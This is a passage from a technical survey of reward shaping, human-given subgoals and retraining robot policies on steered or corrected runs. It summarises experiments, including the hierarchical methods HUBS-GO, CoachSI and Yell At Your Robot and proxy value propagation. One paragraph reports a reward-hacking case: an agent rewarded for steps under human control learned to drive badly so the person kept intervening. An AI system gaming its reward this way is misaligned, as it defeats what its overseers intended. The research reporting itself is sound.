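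No potential can therefore give the robot a lasting preference for the door. The right-hand route is 4 steps worse both before and after shaping. If training stops early, the robot may still favor the door because of a misleading first guess, but more training would remove that preference.

Could some other reward avoid loops and still favor the door? *ViStep-RL* (2026) proves that a reward for moving between levels of progress pays nothing for loops only if it is a difference of potentials. Call the reward for moving from x to y F(x, y), pick any level as 0, and define h(x) = F(0, x). The loop from 0 to x and back must total zero, so F(x, 0) = −h(x). The loop from 0 to x to y and back to 0 must also total zero, so

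h(x) + F(x, y) − h(y) = 0

which means F(x, y) = h(y) − h(x). The function h is the potential.

### A bonus that the robot can earn once

Adding a memory of whether the robot has visited W solves this problem. The memory can change from "not visited" to "visited" but never back, so the robot can't earn the bonus twice by going in a loop. The bonus only has to exceed the reward lost on the detour, which is 4, so a single bonus of 5 is enough to make the right-hand route better.

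In terms of the proof, the bonus is a potential that becomes 5 once the robot has visited W and does not return to 0 at G. The leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) now differs between the two routes, which changes the robot's preference, as intended. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) lists this effect as a risk of one-time bonuses, since they can change which route an agent prefers even though the agent can't collect them repeatedly.

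The state that the policy receives must include the memory. When the robot is two steps along the right-hand route, continuing is worth −8 + 5 = −3 if it has not yet visited W, but only −8 if it has. Without this information, a network will learn a value between the two.

The size of the bonus also determines how far the robot will go to use the door. With a bonus of 5, it takes a detour of 4 steps from one starting point but not one of 7 from another. The bonus should also be small enough that the robot never prefers visiting W and failing to reach G over simply reaching G. Similarly, *Tev* (2026), which trains agents on long tasks, deliberately changes the objective by rewarding partial progress, but still scores any run that completes the task higher than any run that fails. *What Broke & Why* recommends rewarding intermediate steps only if the agent also reaches the real goal. In the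 fork example, the robot would receive the 5 when it reached G, provided it had gone through the door.

A trained robot may never discover the bonus. To reach the door, it must go against its preference twice and then make a lucky choice at the tie. If it goes against its preference on only 0.2% of steps, it reaches the door on about 0.002 × 0.002 × 0.5 of its trips, or one in 500,000. A potential Φ can help. Suppose Φ is minus the number of steps to W until the robot gets there, and 0 from then on and at G. Each step toward the door now has a total reward of 0, and each step away has −2. The robot finds the door sooner, but only the bonus makes the route worth keeping.

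### Subgoals from ordinary people

In *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, Okudo and Yamada (2021) tested whether people without special training can supply useful subgoals for shaping. Ten participants, half of them computer science graduate students, used a web page to place two subgoals in each of two navigation tasks. The agent had to cross four rooms connected by hallways in one task, and steer a ball past obstacles to a target by pushing it in four directions in the other.

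Five other people, all amateurs in computer science, typed instructions for a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a box and move it. An earlier trial had shown that some people did not know how to teach a robot, so the form asked these five to teach it as they would teach their child. All five gave the same two subgoals, first reaching a position from which the arm could grasp the box and then grasping it.

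The potential was η times the number of subgoals the agent had reached in order, where η is a constant, so it stayed high after each subgoal. The researchers compared this method with random subgoals, no subgoals, and a naive potential that was high only at the subgoal itself. The table shows the average amount of training needed to reach a given level of skill. An epoch is a batch of episodes.

| Task and level of skill | Participants' subgoals | Random subgoals | No subgoals | Naive potential |
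|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms, within 50 steps | 36 episodes | 38 | 54 | 376 |
| Ball, within 1,000 steps | 64 episodes | 72 | 101 | 92 |
| Robot arm, 60% success | 75 epochs | 175 | 110 | 189 |

Participants' subgoals performed best in all three tasks, but their advantage over no subgoals was statistically significant only in the ball task. In the four-rooms task, wide variation among the naive runs may have hidden a real difference. Participants' subgoals did significantly better than random ones only in the robot arm task.

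Okudo and Yamada attribute the good results of random subgoals to how often a random state lies on an optimal route. They estimate the chance at about 65% in the four-rooms task, 20% in the ball task and 0% in the arm task. Human knowledge therefore mattered most where a useful subgoal was unlikely to be found by chance. In a companion paper, *Online Learning of Shaping Reward with Subgoal Knowledge* (2021), they let the agent learn the size of the potential during training on the ball task. Random subgoals did about as well as no subgoals, and participants' subgoals did better than both.

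The naive potential has the same form as the potential of 3 at W. The agent gets the reward on arrival and loses it on the next step, so it learns to avoid leaving the subgoal. This made training in the four rooms take about seven times as long as it did without subgoals, even though the best policy is provably the same. The best value of η in both navigation tasks was one hundredth of the reward for reaching the goal, and a much larger value could slow learning.

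In these experiments, people chose places they thought lay on a good route. W is not on the shortest route to G, so using it this way would probably slow the robot down for a while and then leave it going left.

### Filtering out unhelpful subgoals

People sometimes suggest subgoals that conflict or lead nowhere. Ma, Vo and Leong (2024), in *Mixed-Initiative Bayesian Sub-Goal Optimization in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, describe HUBS-GO, a method that learns which suggestions to keep. It works with a high-level and a low-level policy:

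1. A person lists possible subgoals and links those that may belong together or exclude each other. In a maze with a yellow and a blue key, for example, the yellow key belongs with the yellow door, and an agent that has one key does not need the other.
2. The program keeps a probability for every combination of subgoals. At first, all combinations are equally likely.
3. As the agent learns, the program raises the probability of combinations for which the high-level policy's value estimates turn out to be accurate.
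4. The high-level policy chooses more and more often from the most probable combination only.

The agent received a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. Ma and colleagues also added misleading subgoals in the corners of rooms, far from any solution. The table shows the average return over training. The h-DQN method used the same subgoals without filtering them.

| Method | Four rooms | Same, with misleading subgoals | Keys and doors | Same, with misleading subgoals |
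|---|---|---|---|---|
| HUBS-GO | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| h-DQN | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.14 |

Filtering greatly reduced the damage but did not remove it. HIRO, which finds its own subgoals, averaged 0.83 on both tasks, so an agent with misleading advice and a filter did worse than one with no advice. Removing the links between subgoals also lowered HUBS-GO's averages, to 0.71 and 0.74.

This kind of filter scores a subgoal by how much it helps the robot earn the task's reward. At the fork it would probably discard W, since the left route is shorter. Discarding W is fine if the user only suggested the door as a tip, but not if the user wants the robot to go through it.

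### Rewards from maps and from language

An expert can supply a rough map instead of separate subgoals. In *Learning with Expert Abstractions for Efficient Multi-Task Continuous Control* (Jewett and Saisubramanian, 2025), a program finds the shortest path on the map, gives the policy the next place on that path as its subgoal, and uses the negative of the remaining path length as the potential. One map divided the world into grid cells, and another divided it only into rooms and nearby objects.

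With the grid map, the trained policy solved over 90% of mazes that had more walls than any it had trained on. It also delivered objects of new colors 60% of the time. The room map was enough for fetching a key and opening a door, but useless in a one-room maze, because the potential never changed. If one cell of a map covers both sides of a locked door, the program cannot determine which side the agent is on and may set an impossible subgoal.

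Jewett and Saisubramanian suggest that such maps can also express what the user prefers. But they prove that training finds the policy that is best for the original reward, and that with enough training even a very inaccurate map does no lasting harm. By the same reasoning, a map drawn to favor the door would have no lasting effect either.

Language models can now construct the potential. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), the person only has to type a short description of the goal. *STO-RL* (2026) uses a language model to order subgoals and builds a potential from that order. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) uses a language model to propose subgoals and to score each state between 0 and 1 for the current subgoal. Wrong scores can slow learning but cannot change which policy is best, so a language model's mistakes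 do much less harm. For the same reason, none of these potentials could make the robot choose a longer route.

In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) set out to change the behavior itself. They used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to turn each written instruction into two reward programs, one scoring the agent's choice of the next subtask, given the previous one, and the other scoring how it carried out a subtask. In a simulated kitchen, for example, the agent had to move apples and eggs to the sink, alternate between the two, and keep away from a stool when handling an egg.

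For comparison, the same model wrote an ordinary reward that depended only on the current state and action, so it could not express "alternate" because it had no record of what the agent moved last. The bonus for W needs a memory for the same reason. The table shows how many of the trained policies followed the instructions perfectly, counting only rewards under which the agent still completed its task.

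| Task | Ordinary reward | Two-level reward |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver supplies one type at a time and avoid hazards | 12.5% | 69% |
| Move apples and eggs alternately and avoid the stool | 0% | 62.5% |
| Chop salad ingredients in a given order | 10% | 93% |

The salad task most resembles the fork case, because following the preferred order takes extra steps. No policy trained with the task's own reward alone used that order. An ordinary reward could in principle have expressed this instruction, but only one of the model's attempts did so correctly. Thirty people rated videos from the supply and salad tasks on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which method had produced them. For the chopping order, the average rating was 4.47 with two-level rewards and 1.70 with ordinary ones.

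### What one subgoal reveals about a person's aims

Before training on "go through W", a designer has to know why the user said it. The left route may have been blocked. The user may always prefer the door, perhaps because the left route passes a quiet office. Or the robot may have had an errand at W that day. The robot behaves the same way on that trip in all three cases, but the right reward differs. If the route was blocked, the robot needs a better map and no bonus. If the user always prefers the door, the designer should add a bonus above 4 on every trip. If the robot had an errand, the bonus should apply only on days when there is something to do at W.

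More instructions can separate these explanations:

| What the user does next | Left route was blocked | Lasting preference | Errand at W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the request after hearing that the left route is clear | Unlikely | Likely | Likely |
| Asks for the door on a later trip when the left route is clear | Unlikely | Likely | Only if there is another errand |
| Accepts a third route that avoids both the left route and W | Likely | Depends on the reason | Unlikely |
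| Tells the robot to stop or do something at W | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely |

Suppose the three explanations are equally likely at first. The robot reports that the left route is clear, and the user repeats the request. Assume a user would do this 5% of the time if they had believed the route was blocked, and 90% of the time in the other two cases. The probability that the request came from a belief about a blocked route falls from 33% to 3%, but preference and errand remain equally likely, at 49% each.

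A later trip can help distinguish between the tied explanations. Suppose the left route is clear again, and the chance that the user asks for the door again is 5% under the first explanation, 90% under a lasting preference and 20% under an errand. If the user asks for the door, the probability of a lasting preference rises to 82%. If the user says nothing and lets the robot go left, the probability of an errand rises to 84%. Trips without instructions are therefore evidence too, and a designer who records only the instructions will overestimate how much people care about the door.

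Requests can also show how large the bonus should be. A user who accepts a detour of 4 steps values the door at 4 steps or more. If the same user asks for the door when the detour adds 10 steps but not when it adds 20, the bonus should be between 10 and 20. These estimates assume the user knows how long the detours are.

### Subgoals in inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning uses demonstrations to infer a reward under which the demonstrated behavior would be a good choice. Many rewards usually fit the same demonstrations, since adding any potential-based shaping term to a reward leaves the best behavior unchanged.

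Pan and Shen (2018), in *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used subgoals to reduce the number of demonstrations:

1. A person gives one or two complete demonstrations and marks the states that every good route must pass through, such as the doorway between two rooms.
2. The agent tries to travel from each subgoal to the next.
3. If it needs more than the minimum number of steps plus an allowance of 5 to 20, depending on the task, the person demonstrates that stretch only.
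4. The program updates the reward from the demonstrations and the agent's failed attempts, and the agent tries again.

If the robot at the fork had trouble only between the fork and the door, the person would demonstrate 4 steps instead of 10.

Pan and Shen tested the method on three grids and on a simulated parking task with about 5,000 states. They report that it needed only a fraction of the demonstration data that standard inverse reinforcement learning needed, but they plot the difference without giving an overall figure. It also generally needed less data than a version in which the person repeated the whole task after each failure, though that version did slightly better early in training on the largest grid. Random subgoals worked on the smallest grid but not on the next larger one. People chose the subgoals, but a route-finding program produced the demonstrations, so the experiments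 do not measure how much effort real teachers would save.

The method depends on subgoals that every good route must pass through. Pan and Shen point out that states that appear more often in demonstrations usually get a higher learned reward, and they use this to emphasize the subgoals. This could be misleading for an optional subgoal such as W, because the person gives extra demonstrations near the door only because the robot has difficulty there, and the program may assign the door a higher reward as if the person valued it.

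## Training on steered episodes

A designer can also train a policy on recordings of steered runs, without writing a reward. Suppose a robot takes 10 actions a second for ten minutes, and a person gives it a subgoal every 20 seconds. The recording then contains 30 subgoal labels and 6,000 state-action pairs.

A high-level policy chooses the next subgoal, and the labels record that choice, so they can be used to train one. Thirty examples are not many, but ten minutes of work requires only about 30 such choices. A program can copy each label to every image recorded while the instruction was active, but this adds no human decisions.

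Steered episodes can train a policy to act the same way without instructions. The actions in these episodes came from the robot's own policy or from a steering module, such as the one in RoboPrompt that drafts movements, not from the person. If neither can fold a shirt, the episodes contain no shirt folding, and copying them cannot teach that skill. Training on them can still make a rare action common or teach the policy to combine familiar actions in a new order.

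Suppose a policy trained by reinforcement learning goes right at the fork 0.2% of the time. A designer steers it through the door on many trips, then trains a new policy to imitate an equal mix of steered and ordinary trips. The new policy goes right 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.002 = 50.1% of the time. It also rarely turns back, because almost all the recorded trips that went right continued to the door.

But the reward has not changed. The route through the door is 4 steps longer, so if reinforcement learning resumes, one round of the reweighting described earlier, with β = 1, cuts the share of trips through the door from 50% to about 2%. To keep the new behavior, the designer has to stop the reinforcement learning or add a bonus for going through the door.

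### The loop of steering and retraining

Most methods of this kind build on DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). They tested it on a racing game and Super Mario Bros. DAgger addresses the main weakness of behavioral cloning, which is that small errors build up.

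*Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) gives the formulas. In each round, the expert chooses a share of the actions and the learner chooses the rest, so the recordings include states that the learner's own mistakes lead to. The expert supplies the correct action for every recorded state. The program then trains a new policy on these examples and those from all earlier rounds.

With steering, the loop becomes:

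1. Run the current policy on the task.
2. When it goes wrong, have a person give it an instruction.
3. Keep the good runs and discard the rest.
4. Mix the good runs with older data.
5. Retrain the policy and start again.

In the original method, an expert checks every action. Here the person gives only a few instructions, and the robot may act clumsily between them, so the third step matters more.

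Zou and colleagues found that even successful runs can contain shaking, repeated grasps and long detours. Their filter compares the policy's internal features during a steered run with those during each demonstration. It matches the moments of the two runs as closely as possible and gives the run a score:

score = mismatch with a demonstration + λ × max(0, run length / median demonstration length − 1)

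The program finds the demonstration that gives a run the lowest score and keeps the run if that score is below a threshold. λ sets the penalty for long runs. To test the filter, the researchers retrained policies once on 20 successful runs, chosen either by the filter or at random. The filtered runs led to more progress on all three tasks, while the random ones made the robot's movements less smooth.

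This filter could discard what a user wants to teach. If the demonstrations all take the 6-step route, a 10-step trip through the door gets a penalty of 0.67λ, as well as a mismatch for visiting places that aren't in the demonstrations. The designer would need to compare the trip, including its length, with a demonstration of the detour.

### RoboPrompt's retraining results

Zou and colleagues first retrained π0.5 on three real tasks: putting bread in the right slot of a toaster, hanging a cup on a particular peg, and pushing a ball across an uneven platform to a flag. Each policy started from 100 demonstrations, and the ball task used a layout not in the training data. They then repeated the bread task with the diffusion policy and FastWAM. In each round, half the training data came from filtered steered runs and half from the original demonstrations. The table shows the results after two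 or three rounds.

| Test | Reported rise in success | Interventions before | Interventions after |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, average of three tasks | 15.5% | 2.86 | 1.60 |
| Bread task, average of three policies | 21.3% | 2.60 | 0.47 |

The 44.0% and 81.9% drops in interventions reported in the paper are relative changes, since (2.86 − 1.60) / 2.86 = 44%. The paper does not specify whether the rises in success are relative or in percentage points. If a policy started at 50%, a relative rise of 15.5% would bring it to 58%, and a rise of 15.5 points to 65.5%. For the bread task, the paper also calls the measure "success" in one place and "task progress" in another.

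The drop in interventions is therefore easier to interpret, though the number stayed about the same on some of the three tasks. The experiments also did not compare these policies with ones retrained on the same amount of unsteered data, so they do not separate the benefit of steering from that of more training.

### How much the instructions add

*CoachSI* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison with a vision-language model as the coach instead of a person. It used simulated kitchen tasks with several subtasks, such as putting a croissant in a pan and turning on the stove. Two imitation-trained policies could usually do the individual subtasks but often stalled between them. In 97% of attempts after a stall, they made no further progress within 320 steps. Replacing the overall instruction with the correct next subtask raised the chance of completing that subtask from about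 3% to about 13%.

The researchers then retrained one of the policies on different kinds of extra data, using the same amount each time. In the final test, every policy attempted 18 tasks in unfamiliar kitchens without a coach.

| Extra training data | Success |
|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 47.4% |
| More human demonstrations | 49.4% |
| The policy's own successes | 51.9% |
| Successes with a coach that saw camera images | 56.8% |
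| Successes with a coach that read a description of the scene | 59.3% |

About a third of the coached successes began in situations where the policy had failed alone, so they provided examples that its own successes did not. Tao and colleagues retrained only the part of the policy that predicts upcoming images and left the part that produces movements unchanged. The gain therefore came from better choices about what to do next, not from new motor skills.

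When the image-based coach kept steering the original policy during the test, success fell to 41.9% because the coach also redirected runs the policy would have completed alone. Retraining on only the successful runs avoided this problem.

Before retraining, the researchers replaced the step-by-step instructions in the recordings with the overall task instruction. When they kept the original instructions, success reached only 51.7%. The choice of label also determines when the policy repeats a user's detour. If the designer relabels a trip through the door as "go to G", the policy learns to use the door whenever someone asks for G. If the designer keeps the label "go through the door, then to G", the policy gets better at following that request and can still go left on other trips.

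### Training a high-level policy on spoken corrections

*Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) used only the labels. Its two-armed robot had a high-level policy that chose a short spoken-style command every 4 seconds and a low-level policy that carried it out. Both had learned by imitation. A person could say "stop" and then give a correction such as "move a bit to the left", which temporarily replaced the high-level policy's command.

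The system saved each correction with the camera images. To allow for reaction time, it included images from the 2 seconds before the person spoke. The researchers then retrained the high-level policy on the corrections and the original data, and kept the low-level policy frozen. The table shows the gains in percentage points at various stages of each task. Each evaluation used 20 trials.

| Task | Gain with live corrections | Gain after retraining, with no help |
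|---|---|---|
| Packing three objects into a small bag | 25 to 50 | 20 to 45 |
| Making a bag of trail mix | 30 to 45 | 15 to 20 |
| Cleaning a plate | 15 to 25 | 15 to 25 |

Before retraining, the high-level policy rarely corrected mistakes. Afterward, it gave commands such as "open the gripper wider" before the robot retried a grasp. The people who gave the corrections had no background in computer science or robotics research.

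Live corrections also show roughly how much a better high-level policy could achieve. Even when a person chose the commands, the success rate was well below 100%, and the retrained system's rate was not much lower. Shi and colleagues conclude that further progress has to come from improving the low-level policy.

They also tried GPT-4V, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, as the high-level policy, but it made basic errors, such as telling the robot to lower a gripper that was already touching the table. Two years later, the image-based coach in *CoachSI* achieved 91% of the gain from always naming the correct step, though it only had to choose from a short list.

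Later systems get more from each instruction or correction. In *Hi Robot* (2025), a high-level policy turns open-ended requests into short commands for a low-level policy. In *Dual-Actor Fine-Tuning of VLA Models* (2025), a person physically corrects the robot and a fixed rule turns the direction of the correction into a verbal command, so each correction provides both a label and a set of state-action pairs.

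Retraining only the high-level policy does not always help. In *Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies*, Grislain, Kappel and colleagues (2026) studied a high-level policy that generates pictures as subgoals. They retrained each level on the system's own successful runs, using as much data as in the original training, and scored the system by the average number of tasks it completed in a row, out of five.

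| Retrained part | Tasks completed in a row |
|---|---|
| Neither | 2.69 |
| High-level policy only | 2.45 |
| Low-level policy only | 2.86 |
| Both | 2.89 |

The retrained high-level policy chose subgoals that were easier to reach, but the low-level policy had learned from subgoals in human demonstrations and performed worse on the new ones. In *Yell At Your Robot*, people chose commands that the low-level policy could already carry out, which may explain why retraining only the high-level policy was enough. Grislain and colleagues also found that their loop stops improving the robot when the initial success rate is close to zero, because there are almost no successes to learn from. A person's instructions could produce the first successes if the robot has the necessary skills.

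### Turning advice into a policy that needs none

Watkins, Darrell and colleagues (2021), in *Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation*, started with an agent trained by reinforcement learning. Their method has four steps:

1. The agent practices simple tasks with advice as an input and receives a reward for following it.
2. It learns more abstract advice, such as waypoints, by copying runs in which it followed simpler advice, such as directions.
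3. A coach guides it through a new task.
4. A second policy learns from these runs by behavioral cloning, without seeing the advice.

In one set of simulated mazes, the second policy reached the target 85% of the time after coaching with waypoints, compared with 64% after demonstrations and 11% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Watkins and colleagues also counted how much supervision each method needed in similar mazes, treating every reward, demonstrated action or piece of advice as one unit. The best form of advice needed about an eighth as much supervision as demonstrations and less than a twentieth as much as reinforcement learning. This count includes the supervision used to teach the agent to understand advice, which the later savings made up for after four new mazes. The researchers acknowledge that some units demand more of a person than others.

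The second policy can learn only what the coached agent manages to do. A simulated four-legged robot never succeeded in the largest maze with any form of advice. In the smaller mazes, reinforcement learning eventually did better because the coached agent sometimes misunderstood the advice. In a small test with real people, 30 minutes of coaching gave the four-legged robot about the same success as reinforcement learning with 3,000 more units of supervision. Each condition had only two or three runs, and the coaches were researchers.

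In another version, the agent acts alone and the coach adds advice to the recording afterward. The policy trained to follow advice then computes an action for each recorded step, given that advice, and these actions become the training data. A few labels can generate thousands of new state-action pairs this way. This method worked at least as well as live coaching in the mazes but worse in a grid world with keys, doors and objects.

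### Writing corrections into Q-values

Peng, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, train an agent without any reward. A person watches it drive and takes over when necessary. For each state s in which the person has control, the program adjusts the Q-values to reduce

(Q(s, person's action) − 1)² + (Q(s, agent's action) + 1)²

The program moves the Q-value of the person's action toward 1 and that of the agent's rejected action toward −1. In all recorded states, it also moves Q(s, a) toward γ times the highest Q-value in the next state, which spreads the values to actions that nobody labeled. For example, if a person takes over at a fork and goes right when the agent would have gone left, right gets 1 and left gets −1. With γ = 0.9, the step leading up to the fork gets 0.9, and the step before that gets 0.81.

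Giving the agent a reward of 1 for every step under human control did not work. The agent learned to drive badly because that made the person keep taking over. A reward also can't penalize the rejected action, because the car never carried it out and its outcome is unknown.

The following results are from a driving simulator with heavy traffic. TD3 is a standard reinforcement learning method. HG-DAgger is a version of DAgger in which the person decides when to take over.

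| Method | Training steps | Crashes in training | Success in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, with the simulator's reward | 1,000,000 | 1,740 | 70% |
| HG-DAgger | 51,000 | 56 | 4.5% |
| Proxy values, without spreading | 40,500 | 70 | 22% |
| Proxy values | 40,000 | 77 | 86% |

The person controlled the car for about 14,600 of the 40,000 steps, which is much more work than giving occasional subgoals. A program could perhaps get the same kind of data from a steered run by treating the steered action as the person's and recording what the policy would have done without the subgoal, but Peng and colleagues did not test this. The new values would no longer count steps, so a designer could not use them to measure how much longer a detour is and should keep them separate from the original value estimates.

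Human corrections may also be precise in some respects and arbitrary in others. For example, someone who moves a gripper over a hole may always choose the same horizontal position but vary the height. *BEE* (2026) trains a model to predict both the correction and how much it varies. Reinforcement learning then keeps the policy close to the person's corrections where they are consistent and lets it deviate more where they vary.

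### Learning from "more to the left"

Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025), in *CueLearner*, use simpler feedback and can leave the original policy frozen. After an action, the user indicates only the direction in which it should change. A separate network learns to predict the correction, and the program applies it repeatedly:

new action = current action + predicted correction

The process stops when the action hardly changes from one round to the next, or after a set number of rounds. The designer can also limit how far the final action may be from the original.

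The method was tested on policies trained by reinforcement learning, including one that moved a four-legged robot to a goal without hitting obstacles. Rotating the robot's distance sensor by 15 degrees lowered the success rate from 93% to 72%, and training on 500 labels raised it to 82%. In a corridor, the original policy passed obstacles on the left 48% of the time and on the right 48% of the time. After training on about 500 labels that favored one side, it used that side 96% of the time, and its success rate stayed about the same (80% before, 83% after).

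A trained policy adopts a preferred route without new weights, which is close to what the user at the fork wants. But the original policy already used both sides often. In a building unlike those in training, corrections of up to 60 degrees changed the success rate from 68% to 65%, and removing the limit lowered it to 61%. Perfect corrections with no limit would have raised the success rate to 93%, so the problem was learning such large corrections from the labels.

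A program gave the feedback in these simulated tests. In a final experiment, the researchers gave 500 labels themselves in under 40 minutes, each time choosing "clockwise", "counterclockwise" or "already optimal". They used these labels to guide the training of a new policy, which then took a real robot through several obstacle courses with few collisions.

Asking for feedback less often may save effort. In *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muraleedharan and Anamika J H (2025) had a simulated robot arm ask for help only when its learning stalled. The arm learned to pick up a cube every time with about half as many requests as one that always asked. Asking at random moments worked equally well, so the results on this easy task do not show that timing matters.

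### Temporary wishes and conflicting users

Training can make a policy repeat a change that someone wanted only once. In *Yell At Your Robot*, someone might ask for more M&M's in their trail mix, and the system would save the request just as it would a correction to a bad grasp. After retraining, the next person might get extra M&M's too. It is seldom clear from a single request whether the person wants a lasting change.

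Oversampling the trips a user corrected can turn an occasional request into the policy's default. Suppose a user asks for the door on 3 of 30 trips, and the high-level policy learns to pick the most common choice in its training data. If it trains equally on all 30 trips, the door makes up 10% of the choices, so the policy never uses it unprompted. If half of each training batch comes from the 3 corrected trips and half from all 30, the door makes up 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 55% of the choices, so the policy uses it on every trip.

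A designer can reduce this risk by saving trips made without instructions and recording how long each request should apply. The designer should store temporary requests with their original wording in the training data, rather than treat them as examples of the general task. Another option is a separate correction network, as in *CueLearner*, because the user can switch it off.

Users may also want different things. If one always sends the robot left and another always sends it right, a network trained to predict the average action may steer the robot straight into the wall between the two routes. A generative policy would choose each route about half the time, so each user would often get the wrong one. If the system can identify the user, including that identity in the policy's input would let it learn both preferences.

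### Removing one person's influence

Someone who taught a robot may later withdraw consent or turn out to have given bad corrections. *Who Taught the Robot That?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) studies how to remove that person's influence in two simulated tasks. In the first, a robot carries an object through a low or high gap in a wall. In the second, an arm with three joints puts an object on a shelf. The teachers were programs with different preferences about speed, where to put the object, and either which gap to use in the first task or how to position the elbow in the second.

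Three users each had four sessions of ten attempts, and the robot retrained after every session. Half of each training batch came from the current session, a quarter from earlier corrections and a quarter from the original demonstrations. The researchers then reran the whole training history without one user. A good method for removing a user's influence should produce the same policy as this rerun, apart from random variation in training.

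Deleting the person's data and retraining on everything else at once did not achieve this. In the delivery task, the resulting policy differed from the target by 1.30 times the normal random variation. The difference was just as large when every user corrected the original robot, so that no user's corrections could depend on another's. The main problem was losing the training order. Repeating the remaining sessions in their original order worked much better, but only when users had taken full control. The table shows the distance from the target, where 1 is as close as random variation allows.

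| How users corrected the robot | Delivery task | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| By taking over | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| By moving its action 30% of the way toward their own | 1.50 | 1.69 |

In the second case, 70% of each recorded action still came from the robot, including habits it had learned from the person being removed. Other users' corrections therefore preserved those habits. Steered runs probably have the same problem, because the person gives the subgoal and the policy produces most or all of the action. The labels contain less of the robot's earlier behavior, but that behavior still affects the situations in which people give them.

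Continuing to train without a person removes only part of their influence if the program still reuses their old corrections. In one delivery test, a harmful user had taught the robot to prefer one gap, while all the remaining users preferred the other. At first, the robot used the harmful user's gap 66 percentage points more often than it would have without that user's influence. Eight more rounds of training reduced the difference to 10 points when the program kept reusing the old corrections, and to 1 point when the researchers deleted them first.

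Even with a separate add-on network for each user, the arm's success fell from 76% to 2% when the researchers deleted one, because each network had learned to work with the others. A correction network is therefore safer to remove if nothing else was trained while it was active.

It can also be hard to find out who taught the robot a habit. When one of three users was clearly harmful, removing each user in turn identified the harmful one in 85% to 95% of runs. With six ordinary users, the method ranked their influence no better than counting their corrections did.

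An operator can remove a person's influence from the policy by replaying the training without that person's corrections. Operators who want this option should record who gave each correction, the order of the training sessions and the random seeds. The log and any policies saved after the person's first session also contain their influence, so the operator has to delete these after the replay.
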